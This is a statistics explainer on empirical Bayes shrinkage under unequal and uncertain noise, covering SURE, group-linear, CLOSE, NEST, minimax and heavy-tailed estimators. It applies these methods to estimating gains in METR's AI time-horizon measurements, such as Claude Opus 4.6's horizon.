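| Reported gain (doublings) | Estimate with σ = b × reported gain | Most probable gain with σ = b × true gain |
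|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.21 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 3.41 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 5.09 |

For a reported gain of 8, the square-root approximation gives 4.0, somewhat above the exact mode of 3.4. The posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error, is about 3.5. The prior allows negative true gains, but they have almost no probability after a report this large.

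The columns differ because they assume different amounts of noise for small true gains. Suppose the true gain is half a doubling. If noise is proportional to the true gain, σ is 0.25, and a report of 8 would require an error of 30 standard deviations. If σ is calculated from the report instead, it is 4 for every possible true gain, and the same error is less than two standard deviations. Calculating σ from the report therefore makes a small gain plus a huge error a plausible explanation for a huge report, even though small gains have small errors.

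Setting σ from the reported gain works only when σ changes little across the plausible true gains. It fails badly when the reported gain is far from the prior mean, which is also when the answer matters most. A correct estimate can fall as the reported gain rises if extremely large reported gains mostly come from faulty measurements. This requires occasional extreme errors, and noise that grows with the true gain is not enough.

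Even the better model is too simple near zero, because it implies that a true gain of zero would be measured without noise. Two identical releases would still get different scores on a real test. A more realistic noise level is √(a² + b²θ²), where a is the noise that remains when the true gain is zero.

If the relationship between noise and true gains is unknown, an analyst can try to learn it from the data. *Nonparametric f-Modeling for Empirical Bayes Inference with Unequal and Unknown Variances* (Zhao and Sugaasawa, 2026) extends Tweedie's formula to do this. The extended formula uses how common each combination of a report and its estimated variance is, instead of how common reports of each size are. It allows any dependence between the true values and the variances. It also accounts for uncertainty in the estimated variances, which the weight formula treats as exact. But estimating how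 common each combination is takes even more data than the original formula needs.

### How much the shortcut affects Opus 4.6

The calculation for Opus 4.6 used a mild version of the same shortcut. METR calculates its intervals by resampling each model's observed results, so the error of 0.93 doublings applies to a model measured at 12 hours. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is nearer 8 hours, the typical error is probably smaller, because METR has more tasks near that length.

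Suppose the error rises linearly from 0.54 doublings at a true horizon of 4.9 hours to 0.93 at 12 hours. With independent errors, the full posterior then has a mean gain of 0.75 doublings, which raises the estimated horizon from 8.0 to 8.2 hours. The change is small because the error less than doubles over this range and the reported gain is less than one standard error above the trend.

A simpler method, which gives almost the same answer, is to use the error at the forecast value in the ordinary weight formula. The trend predicted a horizon of 7.3 hours for Opus 4.6, where the straight line gives an error of 0.71 doublings, and the formula also gives 8.2 hours. Because the forecast comes before the new measurement, luck in that measurement can't change the weight. This method works only if σ is realistic at the forecast value. It would have failed in the previous example, where the forecast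 was no gain, which would have implied no noise.

### Taking logarithms

When noise is proportional to the true value, an analyst can often avoid these complications by working with logarithms. An error of 10% adds 1 minute to a 10-minute measurement and 1 hour to a 10-hour measurement, but it adds the same amount to the logarithm of each. On the log scale, the noise therefore has the same standard deviation at every true value, so one weight is enough.

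METR's data on human task times fit this pattern. In its March 2026 research note, METR models each timed attempt as the task's true length multiplied by random noise whose natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.78. A typical error is therefore a factor of about 2.2 in either direction, whether a task takes 10 minutes or 10 hours. Among tasks with several successful attempts, METR found no clear sign that the noise in the logarithm depended on task length. Averaging the logarithms of four attempts halves the standard deviation to 0.39, or a factor of about 1.5.

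Shrinkage on a logarithmic scale works with ratios. Suppose a person takes 16 hours to complete a task, similar tasks typically take 4 hours, and the true lengths vary as much as the noise does. The weight is then 0.5, and the estimate is 8 hours, halfway between 4 and 16 on the logarithmic scale. If the person had taken 64 hours, the estimate would have been 16. The estimate always rises with the measurement, and when the weight is 0.5 it rises with the measurement's square root, as the full posterior did for large gains.

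Measuring time horizons in doublings already applies this method, so if the error bars still grow, the cause is something else, such as a shortage of long tasks.

### Other transformations

Logarithms are one example of a variance-stabilising transformation, which makes the noise roughly equal for all true values. A small error in y changes a transformed value g(y) by about the slope of g times the error. To keep the result constant, the slope has to be proportional to 1/σ(θ), where σ(θ) is the noise at true value θ. Adding up these slopes gives

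g(θ) = ∫ dθ/σ(θ)

The best transformation therefore depends on how the noise grows.

| Noise at the true value | Transformation | Noise after transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional: σ = bθ | ln y | b |
| Random counts: σ = √θ | √y | 1/2 |
| Share of n questions correct: σ = √(p(1 − p)/n) | arcsin √p | 1/(2√n) |
| Fixed and proportional parts: σ = √(a² + b²θ²) | arsinh(by/a) | b |

These results are approximate and are most accurate when the noise is fairly small. Arsinh, the inverse hyperbolic sine, behaves like a straight line near zero and like a logarithm for large values. Unlike a logarithm, it accepts zero and negative numbers.

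On a test of 500 questions, the arcsine transformation gives every score a standard error of about 0.022. A rise from 70% to 74% becomes a gain of 0.045, and a rise from 94% to 98% becomes 0.106. If the scores are independent, the first gain is 1.4 times its standard error and the second is 3.3 times, although both are 4 percentage points.

The arcsine scale equalises the noise, but equal gains in ability appear smaller on it near 100%. On the log-odds scale, which the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, going from 50% to 73% takes about the same increase in ability as going from 95% to 98%. On the arcsine scale, the first step is 0.24 and the second only 0.08. The log-odds scale keeps the two steps about equal, but its noise grows near 100%. The ratio of gain to noise is therefore roughly the same on both scales, so neither makes a release near the ceiling easier to measure.

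An analyst who switches to arcsines therefore has to change the prior too. A τ that suits gains in the middle of the test would be too large near 100%, where the same improvement produces a smaller change, so the formula would give too much weight to noisy results there.

Counts can sometimes be analysed without a transformation. *Flexible Signal Denoising via Flexible Empirical Bayes Shrinkage* (Xing, Carbonetto and Stephens, 2016) considers counts that follow a Poisson distribution, where the variance equals the mean. If two such counts are independent and their total is known, the first follows a binomial distribution whose probability depends only on the ratio of the two true rates. For example, if one release made 30 serious mistakes in a month and its successor made 10 in a month of similar work, the successor's share is 25%, and a share of 50% would mean no change. Shrinking the share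 toward 50% uses the correct distribution for the counts and still works if the successor made no mistakes.

### Where transformations fail

A logarithm exists only for positive numbers, but a reported gain can be zero or negative. Noise alone will sometimes make a real improvement look like a decline. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of half the true gain, about 2% of reports will be below zero. Leaving those releases out would make the average gain too high, because it would discard results that noise had lowered. Adding a large enough constant to every gain makes it possible to take the logarithms, but the estimates then depend on the constant.

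The solution is to take logarithms of the horizons before subtracting them. A fall from 4 hours to 2 is then a gain of −1 doubling, which causes no difficulty. Taking the logarithm of a gain already in doublings would bring the problem back.

Converting an estimate back to the original scale can also introduce bias. If the logarithm of a horizon has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, then exp(μ) is the median horizon. The average horizon is higher, at exp(μ + s²/2), because one doubling adds more hours than one halving removes. If we treat the horizon of Opus 4.5 as exact, the median of 8.0 hours for Opus 4.6 corresponds to an average of about 8.4 hours. Without shrinkage, both the uncertainty and the gap are larger. A median of 12 hours with an error of 0.93 doublings corresponds to an average of nearly 15 hours.

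The same difference affects METR's human task times. METR averages successful attempts with the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the times and converts the result back to hours. In January 2026, METR said that using the arithmetic mean would increase these averages by about 25%. The noise model from its March note predicts a 26% increase for a task with four successful attempts. The geometric mean is a better estimate of a typical person's time, while someone budgeting for many tasks needs the arithmetic mean. Using the geometric mean for an older set of tasks and the arithmetic mean for a newer set would create a false gain of about a third of a doubling.

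Taking logarithms also fails to equalise the noise when the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so in that range their flexible curve turns a small error in ability into a large error in horizon doublings. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of their estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. An analyst can avoid this problem by shrinking the ability estimates and converting only the final result to a horizon.

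A transformation does not help beyond about 30 hours, where METR's tasks end. Choosing one requires knowing the shape of the curve there, which can be measured only with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could be unusually flat or steep for those tasks.

### Results beyond the test's limit

When a model scores near the top of a test's range, an evaluator may learn only that the model is above some level. Statisticians call such a result censored. METR currently warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which suggests treating a higher reading as "at least 16 hours" and ignoring the exact number.

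The weight formula can be adapted to do this. If the exact reading y were available, the estimate would be m + w(y − m). When an analyst knows only that y is above a limit c, the missing y can be replaced by the average of all the readings above c that the prior and the noise would produce. With normal distributions, this gives

estimate = m + w × √(τ² + σ²) × λ

where λ = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) and z = (c − m)/√(τ² + σ²). Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the share of the curve below z. The value of λ is large when the forecast is well below the limit, because a reading above the limit is then a surprise. It is close to zero when the forecast is well above the limit.

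Suppose a release's predecessor had a horizon of 8 hours, with τ = 0.5 and σ = 1 doubling. The table shows the estimated horizon for three forecasts.

| Forecast horizon | Estimate if the reading is exactly 16 hours | Estimate if the reading is at least 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 12.1 hours | 13.4 hours |
| 16 hours | 16 hours | 18.1 hours |
| 64 hours | 48.5 hours | 64.8 hours |

In the first row, the final estimate is below 16 hours even though the reading was above it. The limit applies only to the noisy reading, so a release can pass 16 hours by luck when its true horizon is shorter. If other evidence proved that the true horizon was above 16 hours, the analyst should instead remove the part of the prior below 16, and every estimate would then be above 16.

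The last row shows the harm in recording "at least 16" as 16. A forecast of 64 hours already implies a reading above 16, so the censored result adds almost no information, but treating it as an exact reading lowers the estimate by about a quarter. If several releases in a row passed the limit, recording each as 16 would make progress appear to stop. Dropping them would also distort the trend, because the strongest releases would be missing.

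The gain between two releases that both exceed the limit is almost unmeasured, so the estimate should stay close to the prior. An older release that scored 0% can cause the opposite problem. Its score gives only an upper bound on its ability, and therefore only a lower bound on the gain to a successor with a normal score.

METR's limit is less sharp than the formula assumes. Measurements become less precise well before 16 hours, and a reading of 17 hours contains some information that a reading of 15 does not. An analyst could keep the exact readings and use a likelihood that falls steeply toward low horizons and very slowly toward high ones. If METR published the results for each task, the analyst could do better still by fitting the prior and the success curve together, because the model's failures on the longest tasks would limit the estimate directly.

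A test can also have a hidden limit below 100%. If 2% of the tasks are broken, a perfect model will score about 98%. METR points out in its January note that every model's 99% horizon would then come out as zero. Two strong models could both score 98% and appear equal even if one is more capable, because neither can score higher.

People's times on METR's tasks can be censored as well. If someone works for six hours without finishing, an analyst could record the task as taking more than six hours. METR decided against this because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Someone who submits a wrong answer after an hour has not shown that the task takes longer than an hour. Censoring is useful only when the reason for stopping fits the claim that the task takes at least the recorded time.

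Longer tests raise the limit, but they can change what they measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A release whose horizon exceeded 16 hours on the old tasks could therefore get a lower horizon on the new ones, even if the earlier estimate was not too high.

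## How the main estimators compare under unequal noise

Giving each gain its own weight can reduce the error considerably. Suppose half of a set of reported gains have a noise variance σ² of 0.25 and the other half have 4, so their standard errors are 0.5 and 2 doublings. All the true gains come from one prior with a known mean m and variance τ² of 1. The average noise variance is 2.125, so the best single weight is 1/(1 + 2.125) = 0.32. The individual weights are 0.8 for the less noisy gains and 0.2 for the noisier ones. The table gives the mean squared errors.

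| Method | Precise half | Noisy half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gains | 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.125 |
| One weight for all | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Individual weights | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The single weight removes about two-thirds of the average error, because the noisy gains needed heavy shrinkage. But it nearly doubles the error for the precise gains, because four-fifths of the variance in their surprises is real and a weight of 0.32 discards most of it. Individual weights improve on the raw gains in both the noisy and precise halves.

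### When noise predicts the true gain

These weights assume that precise and noisy gains share one prior, which is false if the largest true gains are also the least precisely measured. Suppose that true gains average 0 in the precise half and 2 in the noisy half, with a variance of 1 around each average. An analyst who overlooks this difference would use a single prior with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, of which 1 comes from variation within the groups and 1 from the difference between them. The weights would then be 0.89 for precise gains and 0.33 for noisy ones.

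| Target | Precise half | Noisy half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mean of 1 | 0.22 | 1.33 | 0.78 |
| Each group's own mean | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Nearly all the harm is to the estimates of the noisy gains. The true mean of these gains is one doubling above the target, but the estimates keep only a third of that difference, so they are too low by 0.67 doublings on average. Collecting more releases doesn't reduce this error, because it is a bias.

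The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 depends on the shrinkage target. With a trend forecast of 0.58 doublings as the target and a weight of 0.18 on the reported gain, that gain shrank from 1.29 doublings to 0.71. If releases with such wide error bars typically beat the trend by half a doubling, the target should be 1.08, which would raise the estimate to 1.12 doublings and the horizon from 8.0 hours to 10.6.

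Weighting each measurement by 1/σ², the usual way to average noisy measurements, can make the shrinkage target worse. *An Empirical Bayes Perspective on Heteroskedastic Mean Estimation* (Han, Shetty and Shkrob, 2026) studies many measurements of one common value. In that setting, this weighting gives the smallest error if the noise levels are known, whereas a single very noisy measurement can ruin a plain average. But releases do not share one true gain. In the invented case, this weighting puts the target at 0.12 because it almost ignores the noisy half. The average error rises from 0.78 to 1.34, and the estimates for the noisy gains are 1.25 doublings too low.

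A shared target works better if it suits the noisy gains, because their estimates depend on it most. In the invented case, the best shared target is 1.92, close to the noisy group's mean. With a τ² of about 1.4, this target lowers the average error to 0.55. The error for the precise gains rises only to about 0.28, because their estimates stay close to the reported values.

### Choosing weights with Stein's unbiased risk estimate

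To find such a target, an analyst has to compare the errors of different choices without knowing the true gains. Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE, makes this possible. In the earlier formula for a shrunken gain's expected squared error, w²σ² + (1 − w)²(θ − m)², only θ is unknown. On average, (y − m)² is larger than (θ − m)² by σ², so the analyst can replace (θ − m)² with (y − m)² − σ². This gives

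estimated error = (1 − w)²(y − m)² + (2w − 1)σ²

With w = 1, the formula gives σ², the error of the raw gain. The formula requires no prior for the true gains, so its estimates are correct on average even if the true gains are related to the noise level. However, the estimate for a single gain is very rough, and it becomes useful only when averaged over many gains. For example, if a gain with σ² = 4 and w = 0.2 falls exactly on the target, its estimated squared error is −2.4, although a real squared error can't be negative.

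*SURE Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Hierarchical Model* (Xie, Kou and Brown, 2012) keeps the individual weights τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²) but chooses the τ² that minimizes the average estimated error. One version fixes the target at the plain average of the measurements, and another chooses the target in the same way as τ². Xie, Kou and Brown proved that, as the number of units grows, the second version does as well as the best combination of τ² and a shared target.

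Maximum likelihood, the older approach, chooses the prior that makes the reported gains most probable. Both maximum likelihood and minimising SURE compare each squared surprise with its expected value, τ² + σ², and choose the τ² at which the weighted differences sum to zero. Maximum likelihood weights each difference by 1/(τ² + σ²)², and SURE weights it by σ⁴/(τ² + σ²)³. In the first invented case, maximum likelihood gives a precise gain 16 times as much weight as a noisy one. SURE gives a noisy gain four times as much weight as a precise one, because the choice of τ² affects the noisy gain's estimate more. This helps when the precise and noisy gains have different priors, but if they share a prior, SURE gives too little weight to the precise gains, which are the best evidence about τ.

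Xie and colleagues also give a semiparametric version that drops the formula for the weights. The weights can take any values between 0 and 1, as long as a noisier measurement never gets a larger weight than a more precise one.

The simulations comparing these methods used 20 to 500 units. The table gives the mean squared error that each method approaches as the number of units grows. In the first scenario, noise variances range from 0.1 to 1 and are unrelated to the true values. In the second, each unit's true value equals its noise variance. In the third, half the units have a noise variance of 0.1 and true values around 2, and the other half have a noise variance of 0.5 and true values around 0. The last row is for group-linear estimates, which shrink units with similar noise toward their shared average.

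| Method | Noise unrelated to true value | True value equals noise variance | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.300 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.336 | 0.078 | 0.247 |
| SURE, plain average as target | 0.336 | 0.055 | 0.234 |
| SURE, estimated target | 0.336 | 0.054 | 0.195 |
| SURE, estimated target and free weights | 0.336 | 0.049 | 0.174 |
| Group-linear | 0.336 | 0 | 0.150 |

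When noise is unrelated to the true values, the choice of method makes no difference as the number of units becomes large. With few units, maximum likelihood was slightly better because its assumptions were correct. SURE had a clear advantage in the other scenarios. In the third scenario, the best shared target was 0.15, again close to the noisy group's mean. No single target suits both groups, so the group-linear method had the smallest error.

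### Shrinking within groups of similar noise

*Group-Linear Empirical Bayes Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Normal Mean* divides the range of noise variances into intervals and treats each interval as a separate problem. Every measurement in a group gets the same weight:

1 − c × (average noise variance)/(variance of the reported values)

If the result is negative, the weight is zero. For a group of n units, c equals 1 − 2r/(n − 1), or zero if that is negative, where r is the ratio of the group's largest noise variance to its average noise variance. With equal noise, the method is the James–Stein estimator. It assumes that the prior mean and the right weight change gradually with the noise, so units in the same group need similar treatment. It must estimate both separately in every group.

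The group-linear paper and Xie and colleagues both tested their methods on the 2005 baseball season, using players' batting averages in the first half to predict the second. Players with fewer attempts have noisier averages and tend to be worse hitters, since teams give good hitters more chances, so in this data noisier averages tend to go with lower true values. The table gives squared prediction errors, corrected for noise in the second half, as a share of the error from using the raw first-half averages.

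| Method | All players | Pitchers | Non-pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average for everyone | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| SURE, estimated target | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| SURE, plain average as target and free weights | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Group-linear | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The group-linear method did best on all players together, where noise and ability are most closely linked. Pitchers are much worse hitters than other players, and when the two groups were analysed separately, the SURE methods did better. For pitchers, even predicting the same average for everyone beat the group-linear method.

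These rankings partly reflect luck in one half-season. The group-linear paper also reports results from shuffling each player's hits between the two halves 1,000 times. For non-pitchers, the group-linear estimator's error fell to 0.175, compared with 0.219 for SURE with free weights, which reversed the original ranking. SURE still had the lower error for pitchers.

*Empirical Bayes, SURE and Sparse Normal Mean Models* (Zhang and Bhattacharya, 2017) groups units by their values instead of their noise. It allows several centres and moves each measurement mostly toward the nearest one. This could suit a mixture of minor updates and major releases. But each added centre requires estimating a location, a width and a share of the units, which is a lot to learn from a short list of releases.

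### Letting the target change smoothly with noise

A gradual relationship does not require separate groups. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, proposes a method called CLOSE, which has three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve of the reported values against their standard errors. Its height at σ is the prior mean for units with that much noise, m(σ). A second curve, fitted to the squared distances from the first, gives the prior variance τ²(σ) after subtracting σ².
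2. Subtract m(σ) from each reported value and divide by τ(σ). The true values, rescaled in the same way, should now have the same distribution at every noise level. Estimate the shape of that distribution by maximum likelihood without assuming that it is normal.
3. Calculate each unit's average true value given its measurement, then convert the result back to the original scale.

If the shape is normal, the method reduces to the familiar formula with a different target and weight at each noise level:

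estimate = m(σ) + w(σ)(y − m(σ)), with w(σ) = τ²(σ)/(τ²(σ) + σ²)

The main assumption is that noise can shift or stretch the distribution of true values but not otherwise change its shape.

Chen tested the method on the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates how children from low-income families in each US neighbourhood fare as adults. Neighbourhoods with few such children have noisy estimates and tend to have better outcomes, the same pattern as in the invented case. For each of 15 outcomes, Chen ran 1,000 simulations based on the data and calculated how much of the possible improvement over the raw estimates each method achieved. The simulations allowed the shape of the distribution to differ between 20 bands of noise, so they did not simply build in the method's assumption.

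| Method | Median, using only estimates and standard errors | Median, also using neighbourhood characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Shared normal prior | 30% | 70% |
| Shared prior of any shape | 51% | 80% |
| CLOSE | 87% | 95% |

For one outcome, the shared normal prior did much worse than no shrinkage, with a score of −160%. It shrank estimates toward a precision-weighted average, which gave little weight to the noisy, high-outcome neighbourhoods.

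The simpler version of CLOSE, which assumes a normal shape, achieved a median of 86% without neighbourhood characteristics, almost as much as the full method, so most of the benefit came from moving the target. Adding neighbourhood characteristics also closed much of the gap, because they explained part of the link between noise and outcomes. For AI releases, elapsed time and results on other tests could do the same. If they already predict a large gain for a release near the test's limit, its error bar adds less to the prediction.

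Chen also checked the method on the original data, without assuming a prior. The check makes two copies of each estimate by adding random noise to one and subtracting it from the other, scaled so that the copies' errors are independent. The method is applied to the first copy and tested on the second. Chen used this check to evaluate selections of the top third of neighbourhoods in each of 20 large urban areas. For the median outcome, switching from the shared normal prior to CLOSE improved the selection 3.2 times as much as switching from raw estimates to the shared prior.

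The method can go wrong on METR's horizons because its first step assumes that the width of an error bar can depend on the true value but not on luck in the measurement. A lucky run of successes can both raise a model's horizon and widen its interval. Noisy releases would then appear to improve more because of luck, and the fitted curve would raise their targets. The remedy is again to use the error expected at the forecast horizon.

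### When the noise level is also uncertain

All these methods treat σ as known. If an analyst estimates it from a few repeated measurements, some estimates will be too small by chance. The corresponding gains will look more precise than they are and get too much weight.

Banerjee, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data*, introduce NEST, which corrects both each unit's average and its sample variance. Like Zhao and Sugasawa's method, NEST extends Tweedie's formula to these pairs and allows noise and true values to be related. It uses all units to estimate how the frequency of pairs changes with the average and with the variance. It uses the change with the variance to correct the noise estimate, then uses the corrected estimate in the formula to shrink the average. NEST minimises a weighted squared error that counts mistakes on precisely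 measured units more heavily.

NEST needs many units and more than three independent measurements of each. One of Banerjee and colleagues' example datasets covers 5,000 genes in 27 patients. They report that NEST beat its competitors in many simulated settings but lost accuracy when each unit had few measurements, because choosing how much to smooth the frequencies was then harder. METR's six runs per task don't meet the independence requirement, because they all use the same tasks and share any luck in task selection.

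### Why worst-case guarantees can reverse the weights

Some estimators shrink precise measurements more than noisy ones. Their designers wanted them to be minimax, meaning that their expected total squared error would not exceed that of the raw values, whatever the true values are. The James–Stein estimator has this property when all the noise is equal, but unequal noise makes it harder to achieve.

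Tan (2015), in *Improved minimax estimation of a multivariate normal mean under heteroscedasticity*, explains why. The standard proof of the guarantee multiplies each measurement's noise variance by the relative amount of shrinkage it will receive, and works only if no single product is half or more of their sum. If one is, shrinking that measurement in the wrong direction could add more error than shrinkage removes from all the others.

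Tan's example has ten measurements with noise variances of 40, 20, 10 and seven 1s. If they all shrink by the same fraction, the first accounts for 40/77, or 52%, of the total variance, so the proof fails. Bayesian weights with τ² = 1 shrink the noisier measurements more, which raises the first one's share to 55% when each variance is multiplied by its shrinkage weight. An estimator that James Berger published in 1976 solves the problem by making shrinkage inversely proportional to the noise variance, so each measurement accounts for 10% of the weighted total.

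The drawback of Berger's estimator is that it leaves most of the noise in place. The fraction by which it shrinks a measurement is 40 times as large at variance 1 as at variance 40. The seven precise measurements contribute only 7 of the 77 units of expected squared error, so improving them can't reduce the total much. If the true values come from a prior centred on the target with τ² = 1, Bayesian weights reduce the total from 77 to 6.3.

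Tan's compromise uses Berger's pattern for the noisiest measurements and the Bayesian pattern for the rest. It keeps the guarantee, and its error exceeds the lowest possible under the prior by at most a known bound. That bound can be relatively small when there are many measurements. For Tan's ten measurements with τ² = 1, it is 67.7 units. Bayesian weights would reduce the error by 70.7 units, so the bound ensures a reduction of only 3 units.

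METR's errors are close to the point where the guarantee fails, because Opus 4.6 alone accounts for 47% of the total noise variance among the five releases with standard errors in the earlier table. A worst-case rule could shrink all five horizons by the same fraction, but only slightly. The group-linear method applies the guarantee within groups of similar noise, which avoids reversing the weights, but small groups get little or no shrinkage.

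The Bayesian pattern is more useful for tracking AI progress. The guarantee on total error holds even for true gains that nobody would expect, such as 20 doublings in a month. A reader with good reason to expect gains near a trend gives up a lot of accuracy to get it.

### What works with ten or twenty releases

Most of the theory describes what happens as the number of units, n, grows without limit. Chen proved that the extra error of CLOSE, compared with knowing the prior exactly, falls almost as fast as is possible for any method. But if the curves m(σ) and τ(σ) have only limited smoothness, the bound on this extra error can fall as slowly as roughly n to the power −2/3, so making it 100 times smaller takes 1,000 times as many units. Chen adds that the constants in the bound are probably large.

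In a rare test with few units, Xie and colleagues estimated average house prices in about 20 towns around Sheffield, England, from samples of the sales records, and compared the estimates with the full records. They repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives each method's squared error on log prices as a share of the error from the raw sample averages.

| Method | 10% of sales sampled | 20% of sales sampled |
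|---|---|---|
| James–Stein, same weight for all | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| SURE, plain average as target | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| SURE, estimated target | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| SURE, estimated target and free weights | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| SURE, plain average as target and free weights | 0.56 | 0.52 |

When the target was also estimated, ordinary SURE shrinkage lost all its benefit, and in the larger sample its estimates were worse than the raw averages. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend shrinking toward the plain average with free weights when there are few groups. Free weights are less certain to succeed with AI releases, because every repetition used the same 20 towns with the same true prices.

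The first invented case shows why an estimated target is risky. With ten precise and ten noisy gains, the average error at the right weights is 0.50, but the SURE estimate of that error has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so one target can easily appear better or worse than another by chance. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.07 would take 100 times as many gains.

Group-linear estimates have a similar problem. By default, the number of groups is the cube root of the number of units, rounded down. Ten or twenty releases therefore form only two groups, and a group of three or fewer gets no shrinkage. Even a group of five gets none if its largest noise variance is twice the group's average.

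The next table compares average squared errors for the earlier case, in which the precise group has a true mean of 0 and the noisy group has a true mean of 2. Half the gains belong to each group. In the first and last columns, the analyst already knows τ² and estimates only the target.

| Number of gains | One shared average, τ² = 2 known | Group-linear, weights estimated | Group averages, τ² = 1 known |
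|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.31 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With ten gains, the group-linear method does much worse than a shared average, even though the two groups are different. It performs as well only after 20 gains. Most of its disadvantage comes from estimating a weight in each group. If the analyst knows τ from other evidence, separate averages do slightly better than a shared one at ten gains and clearly better at 20.

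In practice, an analyst would not know that the groups differ by two doublings. With five gains in each group, the observed difference between their averages has a standard error of 1.1 doublings, so even a difference this large could go unnoticed. With ten in each group, the standard error is 0.8. It is safer to shrink the estimated difference toward zero, or toward the difference that other evidence suggests.

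The ordinary formula with individual weights is therefore the most usable method for ten or twenty releases. *Family‐Wise Error Rate Control in Clinical Trials With Overlapping Populations* uses the same formula to shrink average results for a handful of patient subgroups. For AI releases, the target should come from elapsed time and other tests, and τ from a longer record or similar measurements. An analyst can then plot the differences between the gains and their targets against the standard errors expected at the forecast values. If the noisier gains are consistently above their targets, a straight-line adjustment requires estimating only one more number, while NEST and the full version of CLOSE require estimating whole curves.

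Chen's check with two copies of each gain also works for AI releases, since it needs only the gains and their standard errors. But if the copies imitate a split of 90% for fitting and 10% for testing, the standard error of each test copy is 3.2 times the original. With a dozen releases, the check could reveal a serious failure but could not distinguish between two reasonable methods.

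## When an extreme gain should be believed

The estimators compared so far assume that noise is normal. Suppose true gains are normal too, the forecast is no gain, and τ and σ are both 1 doubling, so w is 0.5. A report of 16 doublings then gives an estimate of 8. If that estimate is right, the true gain is eight standard deviations above the forecast and the error is also eight standard deviations. A normal distribution produces a value that high less than once in a million billion draws.

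An extreme reported gain is far more likely to mean that true gains or measurement errors aren't normally distributed than that both are. If true gains are occasionally enormous, a reader should believe most of the reported gain. If measurements occasionally fail badly, the reader should ignore most of it.

### Comparing the tails

Student's t-distribution is a common model for quantities with occasional extreme values. It looks like a normal curve in the middle but has heavier tails, which get heavier as its "degrees of freedom" decrease. With three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, about 1.5% of values are more than 5 from the centre, compared with about one in 1.7 million for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

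The table shows the estimated gain when one of the two distributions is a Student-t of this kind. The forecast is zero, and all gains are in doublings.

| Reported gain | Both normal | Normal prior, Student-t noise | Student-t prior, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.97 | 3.03 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.51 | 7.49 |
| 16 | 8.00 | 0.25 | 15.75 |

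The choice hardly matters for a reported gain of 1 or 2, but for a reported gain of 16 it decides whether the reader accepts nearly all of the gain or nearly none of it. With heavy-tailed noise, the estimate peaks at about 1.0 when the reported gain is near 3, then falls as the reported gain increases. This fall follows correctly from Bayes' rule, unlike the one caused by setting σ in proportion to the reported gain.

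If true gains and noise both have the same Student-t distribution, the estimate for a reported gain of 16 is again 8, but 8 is a poor summary because the true gain is probably close to either 0 or 16, with equal chances of each. The chance that it lies between 4 and 12 is only about 6%. The forum post *when is goodhart catastrophic* describes the same split for another pair of heavy-tailed distributions. A reader should report both possibilities and look for evidence that distinguishes them.

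### The result of Dawid and O'Hagan

Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 gave general conditions under which an extreme observation loses its influence. In *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (2006), Andrade and O'Hagan trace the idea to Bruno de Finetti, who noticed the problem in 1961, and to Dennis Lindley, who suggested heavy-tailed distributions as a remedy.

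The argument starts from Bayes' rule. Let p be the prior density of the true gain and f the density of the noise. After a report of y, the probability of a true gain θ is proportional to

p(θ) × f(y − θ)/f(y)

Dividing the likelihood f(y − θ) by f(y) does not change the posterior, because f(y) is the same for every θ. If f has a heavy tail, such as the Student-t, then f(y − θ)/f(y) approaches 1 for any fixed θ as y grows. For example, an error of 1,000 is almost as likely as an error of 998, so a reported gain of 1,000 is almost no evidence for a true gain of 2 over a true gain of 0. The posterior therefore approaches the prior p(θ), and the estimate returns to the forecast.

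This result requires the report to be the sum of the true gain and an error whose distribution does not depend on that gain. The tail of the noise must flatten out, as just described, and the prior's tail must be light enough that enormous true gains do not dominate the calculation. For Student-t noise with ν degrees of freedom, the prior's tail is light enough if the average of |θ|^(ν + 1) is finite, which is always true of a normal prior. With a heavy-tailed prior and normal noise, the result reverses and the estimate approaches the report.

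Normal noise does not meet the flatness condition. Its ratio f(y − θ)/f(y) is exp(yθ/σ² − θ²/(2σ²)), so a larger observed gain y is stronger evidence for a larger true gain θ. How quickly the estimate grows with y depends on how much probability the prior gives to very large gains. Meeden proved this for a class of distributions that includes normal noise.

Andrade and O'Hagan use "credence" to mean how fast a distribution's tail falls. When a report and a forecast roughly agree, their variances determine how much weight each gets. When they conflict, credence matters more, and the estimate favors the source with the lighter tail.

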